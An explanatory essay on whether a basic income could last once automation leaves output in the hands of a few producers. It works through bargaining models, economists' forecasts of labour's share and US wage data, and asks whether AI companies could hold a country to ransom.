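# Automation, the bargaining power of the few who still produce, and whether a basic income can last

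## The argument in plain steps, and who has made it

*About basic income*, by the educational charity Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, rather than household, in a society, with no means test and no duty to work. BIEN takes no position on the amount or on the tax that should fund it, so a payment of $50 a month qualifies, and so does one that covers rent and food. The question of what happens once people depend on the payment arises only if they could live on it. *What is Basic Income?*, by the Stanford Basic Income Lab, uses a separate term, "guaranteed income", for unconditional cash that goes only to selected residents.

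Artificial intelligence has revived interest in basic income. Most working households live on wages, and if machines take over much of that work, output can grow while most people's incomes fall. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support. He suggested a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. On a companion page with the same title, Anthropic reserves basic income for the worst of three scenarios, in which unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. For unemployment of 5% or 10%, it proposes milder measures such as training grants, wage insurance and larger unemployment benefits.

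Politicians have begun to discuss it too. Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, now accepts that the question deserves serious thought. Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved the other way. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he would now rather give people access to AI's productive power than a fixed cash payment.

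Most of this discussion concerns whether a society will need a basic income and how to pay for it. A separate worry is that the payment would not last even if the money were there. It runs like this:

1. Automation leaves most output dependent on a few producers, meaning the people whose work, or whose machines, the rest of the economy cannot do without.
2. These producers can credibly threaten to stop, to leave the country or to cut off a service.
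3. Everyone else lives mainly on transfers and sells little or no labour. These recipients have lost the power they had when employers needed them.
4. Governments cannot make up the difference by compelling the producers, replacing them or taxing something else.

The transfers therefore shrink, gain conditions, or last only as long as the producers are content to pay.

That conclusion covers three outcomes, and only a shrinking payment would immediately look like failure. A payment that gains a means test or a work requirement is no longer a basic income by BIEN's definition, even if most people still receive it. A payment that lasts only as long as the producers allow it could seem secure for decades.

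The argument also has a gap, because its four premises explain how producers could push transfers down but not why they would bother. Suppose a basic income costs 20% of today's output. If output grows tenfold and the payment still buys the same goods, it will cost 2%. Rich people have fought over smaller shares, but it is no longer obvious that producers would find the fight worthwhile.

Some supporters go further and say that producers would want to pay, because they need customers. Mureithi (2026) points out in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that when households have less income, they spend less and businesses lose sales. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, gives the need for demand as one reason why heads of AI companies favour a basic income. This argument has some force in a slump, when factories stand idle, but it is weak as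 a permanent motive. A company that pays $100 in tax so that people can buy $100 of its goods has given the goods away. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* describes the alternative, in which some 10,000 people own all the automated capital, trade its products with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

### Leverage and fallback

This argument relies mainly on two terms. Leverage is the ability to get a better deal by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. A side's fallback is what it would still have without an agreement.

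A café has one cook. With the cook, it makes $400 a day after rent and ingredients but before the cook's wage. Without the cook, the owner can sell only drinks and makes $150. The cook could earn $120 a day at a school canteen across the road. Any wage between $120 and $250 leaves both of them better off than if the cook left, and if they split the gain evenly, the wage is $185.

Now the owner finds a machine that cooks just as well for $30 a day. The owner's fallback rises from $150 to $370, and the most it makes sense to pay the cook falls from $250 to $30. The cook goes to the canteen instead and earns $120, which is less than before. But if every canteen buys the same machine, the cook loses that fallback too, and with it the leverage to get more than about $30 anywhere.

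A basic income helps a worker bargain with any single employer. With $100 a day coming in regardless, the cook can refuse a bad job. But when café owners as a group also fund the $100, the cook's fallback against them is whatever would remain if they managed to stop the payment. So a basic income strengthens workers in the labour market but can leave them politically vulnerable.

A threat also has to be credible. In the café, a cook with no savings cannot walk out for a month, however valuable the cook's skill is. An owner who has the machine and threatens to close would lose $370 a day if the café closed. Producers in an automated economy would face the same problem, since switching off profitable machines would mean giving up the profit.

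### Three versions that are easy to confuse

The word "producers" hides three quite different groups.

Most people picture this group as scarce skilled workers, such as a small number of engineers whom nothing can replace. Their leverage is real and has precedents. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, give the example of Silicon Valley, where companies competed for programmers with high salaries, stock options, free meals and a laundry service. Companies offered the laundry service to keep people from leaving for a competitor, not because it raised revenue much. Such workers can strike or emigrate, and a government cannot easily confiscate their skills. They can also lose this leverage quickly. Drago and Laine note that the Silicon Valley example held until AI became better at programming, and by June 2026 Amodei was writing that AI models produce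 most of the code at major AI companies.

Owners of machines need no skill to have bargaining power, because they can withhold access to the models, robots and power plants. This leverage rests on legal title, which the state enforces, and on physical control of the equipment. A company can move its profits and its next investment elsewhere, but not a data centre it has already built. A government therefore has options against owners, such as taxing the site or seizing it, that it lacks against a surgeon who declines to operate.

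The problem changes again if the state owns the machines, because no private producer is left to threaten the government. Recipients then depend on a single body that makes the goods, pays the income and commands the police. The worry is that rulers who no longer need their citizens' taxes or labour will stop listening to them. In terms of the premises, the government could easily make up the difference but might see no reason to.

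A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Nationalising the AI companies, for example, would end the owners' leverage but create the problem of the state as owner.

### Who has made the case

The main written versions of the argument all concern owners, or owners and states together, rather than scarce workers. They differ on what would happen to the basic income.

Mary Harrington made an early, brief version of the argument in *Universal basic income will kill democracy* (UnHerd, 2023), when an English pilot was about to give 30 people £1,600 a month for two years. She starts with the Chartists, the nineteenth-century movement for the working-class vote. Many of their demands were eventually met, she writes, because industry needed a cooperative workforce and the authorities feared unrest. A population of passive recipients would have had no such leverage. She then imagines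 a tax base of 100 oligarchs, where "the departure of even one makes a big dent in the coffers", so their threat to leave shapes policy long before anyone votes on it.

The phrase overstates the threat from a single departure. If the hundred paid equal shares, losing one would cost 1% of revenue, which most governments could absorb. The threat becomes serious if ten leave together, or if one of them pays far more than a hundredth. Harrington's prediction also differs from the usual one, because she thinks a basic income may well arrive. She expects democracy to wither around it, with elections persisting as a "toothless ritual" and the payment lasting only as long as the producers allow.

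Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, gives the fullest academic version of the argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and describes two mechanisms that are relevant to basic income.

One source of leverage is market power. If advanced AI stays expensive to build, a few companies would control an input that everyone needs, and they could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access. Automation would also cut income tax revenue just as demand for welfare rises, so the government would have to negotiate new taxes on capital with these companies, which would gain a say in how the money is spent. Carvalho accepts that the companies could no longer threaten to deny access if AI were cheap enough for anyone to run.

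The other mechanism does not depend on how many companies there are. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to avoid riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and halted production. Once machines can do the work, the rich no longer depend on a healthy, educated and cooperative population, and Carvalho concludes that they would have no incentive to support a basic income. The state might not even be able to tax them as it does now. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and buys services, and the state taxes each step. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and keep its house, there are no sales left to tax. Under this mechanism, the transfers fail because the producers withdraw and neglect them, without making any threats.

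This second route does not depend on the premise about credible threats, so showing that no producer could profitably go on strike would answer Harrington's argument about oligarchs but not Carvalho's about a self-sufficient family. The second route still needs the premise about governments, because taxes are compulsory, and a state that can value a robot factory can tax it whether or not the factory sells anything.

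Drago and Laine also worry about neglect, but by institutions more than by rich families. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. When AI replaces their labour, people no longer bring in those returns, which removes the incentive to pay for schools, salaries or a safety net. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists describe in many oil and mineral states. They doubt basic income in particular because a state that taxes its AI companies to fund one could fall behind a state that lets them reinvest the money. This adds the motive missing from the bare argument, since a government might cut transfers under pressure from rival countries even if no one at home wished recipients ill.

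Drago and Laine do not treat the outcome as certain. They write that cultures, governments and institutions have inertia, and that incentives influence outcomes in the long run but do not determine them. They distrust "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power".

Amodei, whose company would be among the producers, shares the concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

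In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI report the worry that a basic income rests on a "fragile equilibrium", but suggest that this may be too fatalistic. By AGI they mean AI and robots able to do almost all paid work. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little: the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Their explanation is that taxpayers make each other pay. When one rich person cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that force him to comply, and each keeps paying because the same courts would act against him too. On this view, recipients do not need leverage of their own so long as taxpayers keep enforcing payment on one another. Trammell and Ho still see why people would want a firmer guarantee, and they rank schemes by how much control over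 capital each gives to citizens.

Matt Bruenig, a writer on welfare policy, points out that most Americans, including children, pensioners and carers, have no job at any given moment, and society supports them anyway. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that more productive technology makes this support easier to provide.

These examples show that people can live on transfers for decades without being able to strike, but they are weaker evidence about a world with few producers. Most of today's pensioners worked for years, they vote, and the workers who fund them expect to grow old and claim the same pension. Tens of millions of taxpayers share the bill, so no single one can bargain over it. The argument about automation assumes that most of these conditions would disappear, but how many would is an open question.

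Someone judging a particular scheme has seven questions to answer:

1. Who would the remaining producers be, and how many: skilled workers, owners or the state?
2. What could they gain by withholding their work or their machines, once their own losses count?
3. How much of the tax base could leave, and how quickly?
4. Could the government override a small group that the economy cannot do without?
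5. What power would recipients keep through votes, protest, law or property?
6. How have governments that already live on a few sources of income treated their citizens?
7. Which form of redistribution would be hardest for a later government, or a determined group of producers, to undo?

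## Working out who the remaining producers would be

Finding the producers in a real economy starts with identifying the work it cannot do without. For each kind of work, this means working out who or what could take over if the present supplier stopped, and how long the handover would take. A bottleneck task is one that no other person or machine can take over, so output falls sharply if the present supplier stops. Control of such a task gives much more leverage than control of any other.

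Suppose a country imports most of its food through one container port. At first 1,000 dockers unload the ships, and the port closes if they strike. The owner then installs automatic cranes, and only 40 technicians understand the control software. Those 40 can close the port by themselves until the owner trains replacements, which might take six months. Later the software becomes good enough to maintain itself. Workers can then no longer close the port, but the owner can, and the country cannot quickly build another.

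The port was always a bottleneck, but the power to close it passed from a large workforce to a few specialists and then to an owner. Economists have tried to work out whether the same would happen across a whole economy.

### Wages when computers can do every job

Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers, but some take far more computing than others. He defines AGI as the point at which computers can do everything on the list with a finite amount of computing, and he assumes that the world's stock of computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" includes the machines and the energy.

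For any one kind of work, the model starts from a simple sum:

work done = human labour + (computing used ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of computing that matches one person's work. If α is 100, 100 units of computing can do the work of one person.

Restrepo then divides the list in two. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep rising unless the economy does ever more of it or pays an ever higher price for it. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, logistics and science. The amount of all other work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price will not rise without limit. Crafts, hospitality and literature may be in this second group, which Restrepo called accessory work in a July 2025 draft and supplementary work in the October version.

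His label describes the task, so energy remains a bottleneck in his sense even when machines could replace everyone who produces it. A worker can therefore do essential work and still have no leverage.

Restrepo first shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose they did only half of it and people did the rest. Output from the computers' half would keep growing, while output from the human half would stay the same. The economy might then have a glut of steel but too few lorry drivers, and an extra hour of driving would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers to do it, however much computing that took.

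From then on, computing sets a ceiling on wages. Suppose that matching an hour of a translator's work takes 100 units of computing, and that each unit would earn $0.40 in some other use. Computing then does the work for $40 an hour, and no employer will pay a translator more than that. If translators earned $30, employers would rush to hire them and free up the computing, which would push the wage back towards $40. Accessory jobs that stay entirely human pay less than their ceiling because so many workers are available. If the wage rose above the ceiling, employers would automate the job.

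Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to pay for work, and capital's share is the part that goes to owners of property. Imagine an economy with 1,000 workers, each worth 100 units of computing at $0.40 a unit. As the stock of computing grows, their pay does not change but the economy does:

| Stock of computing (units) | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
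| 100,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | 50% |
| 900,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | 10% |
| 9,900,000 | $4,000,000 | $40,000 | 1% |

If all 1,000 workers walked out, the economy would lose $40,000 an hour in every row. That would be a disaster in the first row and a 1% loss in the last. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

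Restrepo shows that workers' total pay in this model is at least as high as before AGI, because any group of them could in principle set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to earn. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it, and total wages could fall. The result covers only total wages, so a particular profession can still lose badly. If computers also do scientific research, as in an extension of the model, technology keeps improving and the wage ceiling rises with it, but labour's share still shrinks towards zero.

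The model describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. Restrepo's numbers suggest that the end point was distant when he compiled them. He puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the world's computers. This comparison is very rough, because computing has grown quickly since 2023 and a computer may need much less than a brain's worth of it to do a particular job.

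The transition may matter more for basic income than the end point, and Restrepo describes two versions of it. If computing is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise along the way. If know-how is scarce, computing is plentiful and each job is automated as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate then earn large premiums, like the 40 technicians at the port, and lose them suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. These workers would therefore have the most leverage during the transition, around the time many other people were losing their jobs and a government might be introducing a basic income.

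The turning point for wages comes earlier in other models. In one, wage growth can reverse once machines do roughly a third of "intelligence tasks", according to the notes for the podcast episode *ioana marinescu on insuring workers*.

### Whether machines and workers need each other

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past and probably right about the future. The difference depends on whether capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, complements workers or substitutes for them.

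Hammers and hands are complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when more capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

Suppose 100 machines earn $10 a day each and the workers earn $2,000 between them, so capital's share of income is a third. The owners then double the machines to 200. If each machine's earnings fall steadily to $4, the machines together earn $800, the workers earn about $2,900, and capital's share drops to 22%. If each machine's earnings fall only to $8, the machines earn $1,600, the workers earn about $2,300, and capital's share rises to 41%. The workers gain in both cases, but in the second, where machines substitute for them more easily, they gain about $300 while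 the owners gain $600.

Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labour have been complements so far. Capital's share of income in rich countries has long stayed between 20% and 40%, even though the stock of capital has grown enormously. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Finally, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries, whereas growth should have accelerated if machines could already expand production without workers.

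This pattern breaks once robots can do everything hands do, including making more robots. An extra robot then stays useful however many there are. The robots multiply and the number of workers does not, so the owners' income keeps growing and capital's share of total income rises towards one. The table above shows the same process, with computing in place of robots.

Trammell and Patel need to assume only that each human-made product has a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not move their spending to the human version as the machine version gets cheap. People could still work, and might even earn high wages, so this condition is weaker than robots replacing everyone. A critic should attack the assumption that such close alternatives exist for every product.

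### Work that people want from people

Critics of this conclusion often start with farming, where machines now do nearly all the work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that this did not make workers poor or machine owners rich, though someone in the eighteenth century might have predicted both. Real income per American worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and the makers of combine harvesters are a tiny part of the economy.

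Displaced farm workers found other work that machines could not do. The farming example is therefore good evidence against the claim that automating a large sector must ruin workers, but weaker evidence against Restrepo, who assumes that machines can also do whatever work the displaced workers would move to.

A better objection is that some services may stay human because buyers want a human to provide them. The outcome then depends on how people spend as they get richer. If households always spend a fifth of their income on live music, nursing, teaching and other services that they want only from people, labour's share can never fall below roughly a fifth, however productive the machines become. But if they want only a fixed number of concerts and haircuts, their spending on these stops growing once they have enough, and labour's share shrinks as the rest of the economy expands. Trammell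 and Patel accept that labour's share could even rise if people remained essential for some important goods, because spending would shift to whatever was still scarce.

Restrepo thinks machines may be able to imitate the human touch. He asks whether someone with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Many people might not. The argument is less persuasive for services people value because of who provides them, such as a live performance, a priest's blessing or a visit from a friend, since no amount of computing can make the provider a person. We cannot tell from existing data how much people would spend on such services, because no society has yet had close machine alternatives to most of them.

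Technology policy might also keep workers scarce. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish technologies that automate tasks from those that make human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think labour's future partly depends on which kind companies build. Trammell and Patel agree that societies have some choice but doubt that it can last. If growth continues and labour keeps a fixed share of it, wages rise without limit, and so does the reward for building machines that replace workers. This objection is strong over a century, but steering technology could still make a large difference over the next two or three decades, which is as far ahead as most legislators plan.

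If the human-services case is right, millions of people would still work as nurses, musicians and teachers, and fewer would live mainly on transfers. That would weaken a premise of the worry about basic income, that everyone outside a small group of producers sells little or no labour. It would not create a new group of powerful producers, because most of these workers could not threaten to bring down the economy. Nurses are a partial exception, since a long nursing strike is dangerous even in a rich society.

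### Where the United States stands

The main official measure of labour's share covers American businesses outside farming. It stands at its lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, traces it back to a peak in 1960:

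| Quarter | Labour's share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was lower still at 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it falls below half. The three-point difference from the previous figure is not a drop over one quarter, because this measure divides by the income of the whole economy, including housing and government, and leaves out what self-employed people earn.

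AI probably explains little of the long decline in workers' share of business income. The share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so about seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 went before modern AI arrived. The share has fallen by an average of 0.4 points a year since 2000, and at that pace workers would still receive more than 40% of business income in 2050. The decline would have to be much faster for the share to get anywhere near the 1% that is possible in Restrepo's model once computing is plentiful enough, and a few bad quarters are not enough to show that it has sped up. Corporate profits did jump, though, rising by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, compared with $74.4 billion in the first, according to Crosby.

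The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, said at Yale in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and that AI was even adding jobs in places. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) also reports his warning that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. That pattern is consistent with machines that can do a profession's entry-level tasks but not its hardest ones. If so, experienced workers in exposed occupations could gain bargaining power for a time while new entrants struggle to get hired.

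By the port test, the producers in the United States in late 2026 are still the workforce. More than half of business income goes to employees' pay, and output would collapse if most employees stayed at home. The premise that only a few people will produce is a forecast, and anyone who relies on it needs to explain what would change and by when.

### Whether few owners would have market power

Even if the forecast comes true and most income goes to capital, a few owners would not necessarily be able to dictate terms. Matt Bruenig thinks it is implausible that AI companies will become all-powerful. To take a large part of national income, he argues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to sell AI at a price far above cost, and their customers have too many alternatives for that. OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch between models with almost no effort, listed 650 of them when he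 wrote. Many are open models, whose developers publish the trained system so that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it.

Figures from September largely support what he says about the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, and the open model costs 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. On average, open models trailed by about four months. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, adds that open models can limit what the leading companies charge without winning many customers, because it is enough that customers are able to switch.

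A four-month lead still has some value. The closed leader was charging about two-thirds more than the best open model, so some buyers evidently think the difference is worth paying for. Mozilla estimates that this lead lets closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, and for shorter tasks either kind will do. But list prices don't show how much of the extra is profit, because a company could charge a high price and still have a small mark-up if its model is expensive to run.

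Bruenig's argument also depends on companies continuing to publish open models, which they do for their own reasons. Patience reports that in October Meta sold access to its best model and gave away a different one. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. A ban or a change of strategy could widen the gap between open and closed models, although nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If every closed company cut off service tomorrow, a country with enough computers could keep using AI that is some months old.

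Bruenig is right that an open model costs nothing to someone with the hardware to run it, and Patience reports that Meta's runs on two desktop computers, but running AI for a whole economy takes data centres, chips and electricity. Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, which would leave about a third after three years. A country with a free model but no supply of new chips would soon struggle to run it on that scale. The more freely models circulate, the more the question of market power concerns the companies that own and supply the computing rather than those that train the models.

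Competition in computing could also shrink. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Some smaller companies already look vulnerable. Patience reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, has struggled as interest rates rose on its heavy borrowing. Today's competition therefore gives more reason to doubt that owners have market power now than to expect that they never will.

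In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero even under perfect competition, with no mark-ups. Computing earns nearly all the income because it does nearly all the work, even if thousands of rival companies own it. So even if Bruenig is right that no AI company can force a country to meet its demands, most people may still end up with little income from work. Recipients would then have little leverage, but so would each producer, since a customer or a government could turn to a competitor.

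By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. That is extremely unequal, but the top 1% is well over a million households, far too many to organise a shutdown. The power to withhold output lies with the executives and controlling shareholders who decide whether a data centre runs. A country could have very concentrated wealth but scattered control, or widely held shares but a single board that controls the only supplier. The second is more dangerous for a basic income, even though its wealth statistics look fairer.

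### Common mistakes

Finding the remaining producers means asking which inputs lack a substitute and who controls them. The most common mistake is to count lost jobs instead. An economy can lose most of its existing jobs and still need nearly everyone, if new kinds of work replace the old. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. An economy can also become dependent on a single supplier while keeping almost all its jobs, as would happen if every hospital, bank and power station ran on the same company's software. Counting lost jobs does help to predict how many people will need income support.

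Another mistake is to confuse how important some work is with how hard a worker is to replace. Farmers feed everyone, but a single farmer who stops work causes no shortage, because thousands of others grow the same crop. Pay can also mislead. A very high salary may come from a real lack of substitutes, or only from the large amount of computing needed to copy the work. In the second case, the employer loses almost nothing when the worker leaves.

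Most of the profit from a new technology has historically gone to people other than its inventors, Trammell and Patel note, though forecasters tend to assume that the inventors will collect the gains. Most of the growth that railways made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold goods. If that happens with AI, a list of leading AI companies would be a poor guide to the remaining producers. Chip makers, electricity suppliers or companies with exclusive data might matter more.

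Finally, an answer to this question goes out of date. If a legislator designs a basic income around the group that is currently most powerful, such as a handful of AI engineers, the power could move a few years later to whoever owns the data centres.

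## Measuring what producers could gain by withholding

Producers who control a bottleneck gain leverage only if withholding hurts the other side enough to win concessions worth more than the producers' own losses. They have four main things they could withhold, and their losses would differ greatly depending on which they chose.

| What they withhold | What it costs them | When the threat is credible |
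|---|---|---|
| Work | Their pay | They have savings and act together, and nobody else can learn the job quickly |
| Investment | The return on the project | Another project or country offers nearly as much |
| Access to an AI service | Sales to the customer they cut off | The customer buys a small part of their output and has no good alternative |
| Campaign money | Almost nothing | Politicians cannot raise it elsewhere |

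Strikes are the most visible threat and often the hardest to sustain, because strikers lose pay from the first day and each would like to go back to work while the others hold out.

Companies can hold back investment without organising, since each one can build its next data centre somewhere else. This usually works slowly, because the existing machines keep running. It may work faster with AI, because processors lose value so quickly that a country where nobody bought new ones would feel the shortage within a year or two. But the owners' income from the existing processors would shrink just as fast.

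An AI company could cut off a whole country, and Carvalho adds that it could also harm firms it disfavoured by denying them critical applications. If a company makes 1% of its sales in a small country whose hospitals and banks run on its software, cutting the country off would cost it 1% of its revenue and could paralyse the country. The company might carry out such a threat even at a loss, so that its other customers would take the next one seriously. It would have much more to lose in its largest market.

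Campaign money is the cheapest thing to withhold, because a donor who gives nothing saves the money. According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that no other interest group could match business in politics, because companies have far more money, already employ professionals who can lobby, and have easy access to officials. But a threat to stop donating is weak if rival donors would make up the difference.

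### Splitting what an agreement adds

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides would divide a gain that neither could make alone. Each side gets its fallback plus a share of whatever the agreement adds to the two fallbacks combined. If their bargaining strength is equal, they split that extra amount in half, as the café owner and the cook did when they settled on $185.

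Suppose an economy's output is 100. If the producers withdrew, everyone else could still produce 20. The producers alone would have only 5, because they would lose their suppliers, their customers and the courts that protect their property. Separately the two sides would have 25, so agreement adds 75, and each side gets half of that:

- producers: 5 + 37.5 = 42.5
- everyone else: 20 + 37.5 = 57.5

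If open AI models, spare data centres and trained replacements would let everyone else produce 80 without the producers, agreement adds only 15, and the producers take 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. That is less than a third of what they got before for the same work.

The producers' own fallback matters just as much. Carvalho's self-sufficient family needs very little from anyone else. If producers could make 75 by themselves, agreement would add only 5, and everyone else would end up with barely more than their fallback:

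| Case | Everyone else's fallback | Producers' fallback | Producers get | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Good substitutes | 80 | 5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Self-sufficient producers | 20 | 75 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, producers get half of (output + the producers' fallback − everyone else's fallback). Everyone else therefore gains 5 whether the government raises their fallback by 10 or lowers the producers' by 10.

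The two sides may not have equal bargaining strength. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two sides take turns making offers, the more patient side gets more. Rich producers can wait a year for a settlement, much longer than a household that needs next month's payment. If the producers' patience won them three-quarters of what agreement adds, they would get about 61 at the starting point, but only about 16 if everyone else had good substitutes. Substitutes protect even people who bargain badly, because the producers can never get more than output minus everyone else's fallback.

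Fallbacks also change with time. A country's fallback might be only 20 at first and reach 80 after six months, once replacements had learned the job. Over a five-year agreement its average fallback would be 74, and the producers would get 15.5. In this example the producers get only 3 points more than they would if replacements were ready immediately, so the time it takes to replace a supplier is one of the most useful things a government can find out.

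To see what these figures mean for a basic income, we need to compare them with what the law already gives each side. Suppose taxes currently leave the producers with 35. At the starting point, they could credibly press for another 7.5. If the basic income cost 25 and the government took the whole concession out of it, the payment would shrink by 30%. With good substitutes, the producers already have far more than a walkout could win, so they would have no good reason to threaten one.

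This calculation treats everyone except the producers as a single negotiator. In practice a government bargains for them, and it may protect pensions or the army before the basic income. The calculation also assumes that producers may lawfully withhold whatever they like, but a government can change the law.

### Rivals and partners

Nash's rule for two sides leaves out competition among producers. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, handles larger groups. If the members of an economy arrive one at a time and each gets credit for the output their arrival adds, a member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

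For simplicity, suppose that producers alone can make nothing and that everyone else, counted as one member, can make 20. A single producer gets credit for 80 if everyone else arrives first, because output then rises from 20 to 100, and gets no credit if the producer arrives first. The producer's average credit over these two orders is 40, the same as under Nash's rule.

Now suppose there are two producers, A and B, and either could do the whole job. There are six orders, and A adds something in only one of them: everyone else, then A, then B. In the other five, A arrives either before there is anyone to work with or after B has already made A unnecessary. A's average is 80 ÷ 6, or 13.3, and so is B's. Adding more rivals weakens them further:

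| Interchangeable producers | Each gets | All producers get | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 92.7 |

In every row, the producers do the same share of the work, and output would fall from 100 to 20 if they all stopped. But only a producer who is hard to replace can charge much for that work. Two rivals could recover the full 40 by merging or agreeing to act together, which is one reason Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool. If they undercut each other instead, the price of their work could fall until it only covered their costs. The 13.3 is an average between a cartel and a price war, not a forecast of either.

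Now suppose two producers depend on each other. A is the only chip maker, B is the only electricity supplier, and output stays at 20 unless both take part. Each adds 80 only when it arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders, so each gets 26.7. Together they get 53.3, more than a single monopolist would, and everyone else gets 46.7.

A merger between two producers would help everyone else if each were irreplaceable, but harm them if the two were rivals. Counting companies is therefore not enough to measure the danger. An AI supply chain with one dominant chip designer, one dominant chip factory and one dominant cloud provider could threaten a basic income more than a single company that owned all three.

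### When governments depend on private investment

Competition between companies does not keep investment from falling when a policy makes it unprofitable for all of them at once. Each company then withholds investment for its own reasons, with the same effect as an organised strike.

Lindblom built a theory of democracy on this point in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". In Farrelly's summary (*Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, 2007), many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. Governments cannot compel people to invest or hire, so they must offer inducements. Farrelly argues that no party would double the minimum wage overnight because the job losses and capital flight would outweigh the benefits.

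In a 1977 book that Blokland quotes, Lindblom argued that officials give business a privileged position without being "bribed, duped, or pressured", because they know they will lose office if jobs and growth disappear. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about 1.1 million workers. The factory was expected to bring 12,000 jobs at first and perhaps 40,000 later. The plans included clearing 300 hectares of forest, building access roads and moving a railway station two kilometres. Even so, residents could appeal and environmental checks continued. Production was due to start in July 2021, but the factory opened in March 2022.

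The example fits Lindblom's view, since he never claimed that business always wins. In 1977 he thought governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades. Blokland says this trend reversed in the 1980s.

In Lindblom's account, this punishment reaches voters mainly through their jobs. After automation, people living on a basic income would have no job to lose, but their payments would depend on tax revenue, which falls when investment does. Governments might therefore worry less about unemployment and more about losing tax revenue.

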